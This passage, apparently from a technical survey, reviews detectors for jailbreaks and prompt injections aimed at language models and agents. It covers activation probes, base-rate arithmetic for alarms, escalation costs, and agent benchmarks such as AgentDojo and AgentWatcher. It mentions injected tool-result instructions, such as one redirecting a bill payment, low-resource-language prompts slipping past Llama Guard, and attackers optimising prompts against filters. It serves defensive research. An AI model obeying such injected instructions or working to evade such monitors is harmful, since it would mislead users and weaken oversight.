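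Combining several positions kept the loss to at most 0.5 points when the typos were close together, but the loss was about 3.8 points when they were spread through the message. When David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and read the probe there, the single-position probe's loss fell to 0.6 points. Reading every position therefore helps most when the disturbance is local. A chain built on probe scores could still make errors, because one typo may distort several neighbouring scores.

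Cunningham and colleagues deal with isolated errors by averaging each score $z_t$ with those just before it during training:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k},\qquad M=16$$

One token at +10 after fifteen at −1 gives an average of −0.3, still on the harmless side of zero, while sixteen tokens at +1 give an average of +1. In practice, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it stores only one number.

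The training labels cover whole exchanges, so if a harmless opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges, ordinary training pushes the probe to give it a probability of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, with $\tau=1$. Three positions with averages of −4, −2 and +3 get weights of 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992, so the first two hardly affect training. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and together they worked best. The probe produces a score at each token, but the scores measure harmfulness and don't show which words an attacker added.

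A single position can be enough if the training data include the right attacks. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. The probes read one position just before the model's reply. Across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC was 0.934 to 0.979 on unseen attacks, tasks and agent instructions. These values are slightly optimistic because the researchers picked each model's best layer on the same test data.

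In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes generalised poorly from short to long inputs. They designed probes that handle long inputs better, but broad generalisation also required varied training data.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary prompts. Among 100,000 prompts, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 999 ordinary prompts, so only about 8% of the 1,089 prompts it flags are attacks.

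In general, with a share $\pi$ of attacks, a detection rate $r$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The next table keeps detection at 90%. The first column of results uses the share of attacks in Alshaalan and Rodrigues' stream. The last column uses a measurement from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, in which Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses.

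| False-positive rate | 4.2% attacks | 1 attack in 1,000 | 1 page in 124,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 8% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 47% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 90% | 7% |

Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 4.2% to resemble the share of toxic and unsafe inputs in real traffic. Those inputs include plain harmful requests, so optimised suffixes are probably much rarer. Llama Guard 1's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 1.1% of the benign prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would fall from 77% to about 7%.

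The web figure is a minimum, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases and would miss injections with other wording. It also may not match what an agent encounters, because agents don't visit pages at random. Suspicious phrases can be misleading, since only 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in the main collection were confirmed as injections. The benign matches included tutorials, documentation and news about prompt injection.

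Raising the detection rate from 90% to 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate increases the share of alarms that are real attacks only from 8.3% to 8.9%. Keeping detection at 90% and lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises that share to 47%. Defenders therefore need to know how many attacks a filter catches at a low false-positive rate, which AUROC can hide. In Chennabasappa and colleagues' private English test, the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.98 but caught 97.5%.

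### Blocking, deleting and escalating

The harm from those 999 false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged prompts. If it blocks them, 999 ordinary requests fail for every 90 attacks it stops. If it deletes only the suspicious span, most of each request remains, but the user may get a wrong answer without knowing that anything is missing. To delete the span, the system also has to know where it is, and a filter that classifies the whole prompt doesn't provide that. *LlamaFirewall* describes a coarser option for agents, in which the system drops a flagged web page from the model's context.

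Escalation sends the flagged prompts to a slower second check. At Llama Guard 1's speed, checking the 1,089 flagged prompts takes about ten minutes of computing time, compared with about 15 hours for all 100,000. If the second check also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary prompts, and its errors are independent of the first filter's, 81 attacks and about ten ordinary prompts remain flagged. The share of flagged prompts that are attacks rises from 8% to 89%, but the second check misses nine attacks that the first filter caught.

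Real filters share some of their errors, so the gain from combining them is usually smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which made the probe useful to combine with an external classifier. In their production trial, the system flagged fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe had escalated.

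A defender can choose among these actions by comparing expected costs. Let wrongly blocking a prompt cost 1 unit, missing an attack 50 and running the second check 0.01, with the same error rates as before. If $p$ is the probability that a prompt contains an attack, the costs are

- $50p$ for letting it through
- $1-p$ for blocking it
- $0.01+5p+0.01(1-p)$ for escalating it.

Escalating an alarm gives the lowest expected loss when $p$, the probability that the alarm is real, is between about 0.04% and 16%. An alarm with an 8% chance of being real should therefore get a second check rather than an immediate block. The thresholds depend on the losses, and they require probabilities calibrated for the traffic in question.

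False alarms do more harm when a filter protects an agent, because one alarm can end a task with many steps. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared filters on AgentDojo and on WASP, a benchmark for web agents. The table gives the agent's task score without attacks and the attack success rate. The attack success rates for AgentDojo are for one of the two attacks tested.

| Filter | AgentDojo task score | AgentDojo attack success | WASP task score | WASP attack success |
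|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| DataSentinel | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| PIGuard | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| AgentWatcher | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

PIGuard flagged 0.3% of benign prompts in BELLS-O's injection tests, but the WASP agent can do almost nothing when PIGuard filters its inputs. If each task involved ten independent checks, a false-positive rate of about 22% per check would be enough to cause this. The filter apparently classifies many ordinary web pages as attacks, so a low false-positive rate on short prompts may not hold when the filter is used with an agent.

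Prompt Guard's loss on AgentDojo may be partly due to the choice of threshold. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared filters on the same benchmark, assuming that false alarms reduce the agent's task performance by 3%, which is much less than the loss in the table.

When a probe raises an alarm, the system built by Dong and colleagues adds a short warning about injections to the start of the model's reasoning and lets the agent continue. On difficult AgentDojo settings, the attack success rate fell from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B. With this approach, a false alarm leads to some extra reasoning instead of a failed task.

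### Access, speed, data, languages and explanations

The practical requirements of the filters differ as much as their accuracy:

| Filter | Access to the protected model | Added time | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' chain | none | one run of a small GPT-2 | none | label for each token |
| Change-point detector | next-token probabilities | almost none | none, but examples to set the threshold | verdict and estimated onset |
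| Prompt Guard 2 | none | 19 or 92 ms for 512 tokens | attacks and benign texts | verdict |
| Llama Guard 1 | none | 550 ms per prompt | texts labelled safe or unsafe | verdict |
| Activation probe | hidden states | almost none | labelled prompts or exchanges | score |

The two times for Prompt Guard 2 are for its 22-million and 86-million-parameter versions, which Meta timed on an A100 graphics card. Llama Guard's time comes from a faster card, so the gap on equal hardware would probably be wider. Probes add little computation because the protected model has already computed the states they use. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

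A company that uses another firm's model usually can't read its hidden states. Dong and colleagues suggest running a small open model alongside it and probing that model's hidden states instead, which requires an extra model run. Their probe for Qwen3-8B did about as well on transcripts from other models as those models' own probes did.

Probes can also learn from fairly little data. With 256 training examples, the Qwen3-8B probe reached an AUROC of 0.909 on the strictest test. A new kind of attack may still require new examples.

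How well a detector handles a language depends on the model that processes the text. On machine-translated attacks, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.995 and the smaller one 0.942. Dong and colleagues' probe, trained in English, scored 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese. Neither result covers a language as poorly represented in training data as Zulu, in which prompts got past Llama Guard. In such languages, the chain may make the opposite error and flag ordinary words.

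Token labels show which words caused an alarm but not why they are dangerous, and a plain verdict shows neither. AgentWatcher, by Wang and colleagues, provides both. It uses attention to find the passages that influenced an agent's action, then has a language model check them against written rules, give a short reason and quote the injected text. In one example, the agent had to pay an electricity bill, and the monitor quoted an instruction to send money to a different account. Users can change the rules, for instance to permit instructions from an email that they asked the agent to follow. A surprisal-based chain cannot express such rules.

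An attacker can optimise a prompt against any of these filters, so detection rates on fixed sets of attacks probably overstate the protection the filters give.
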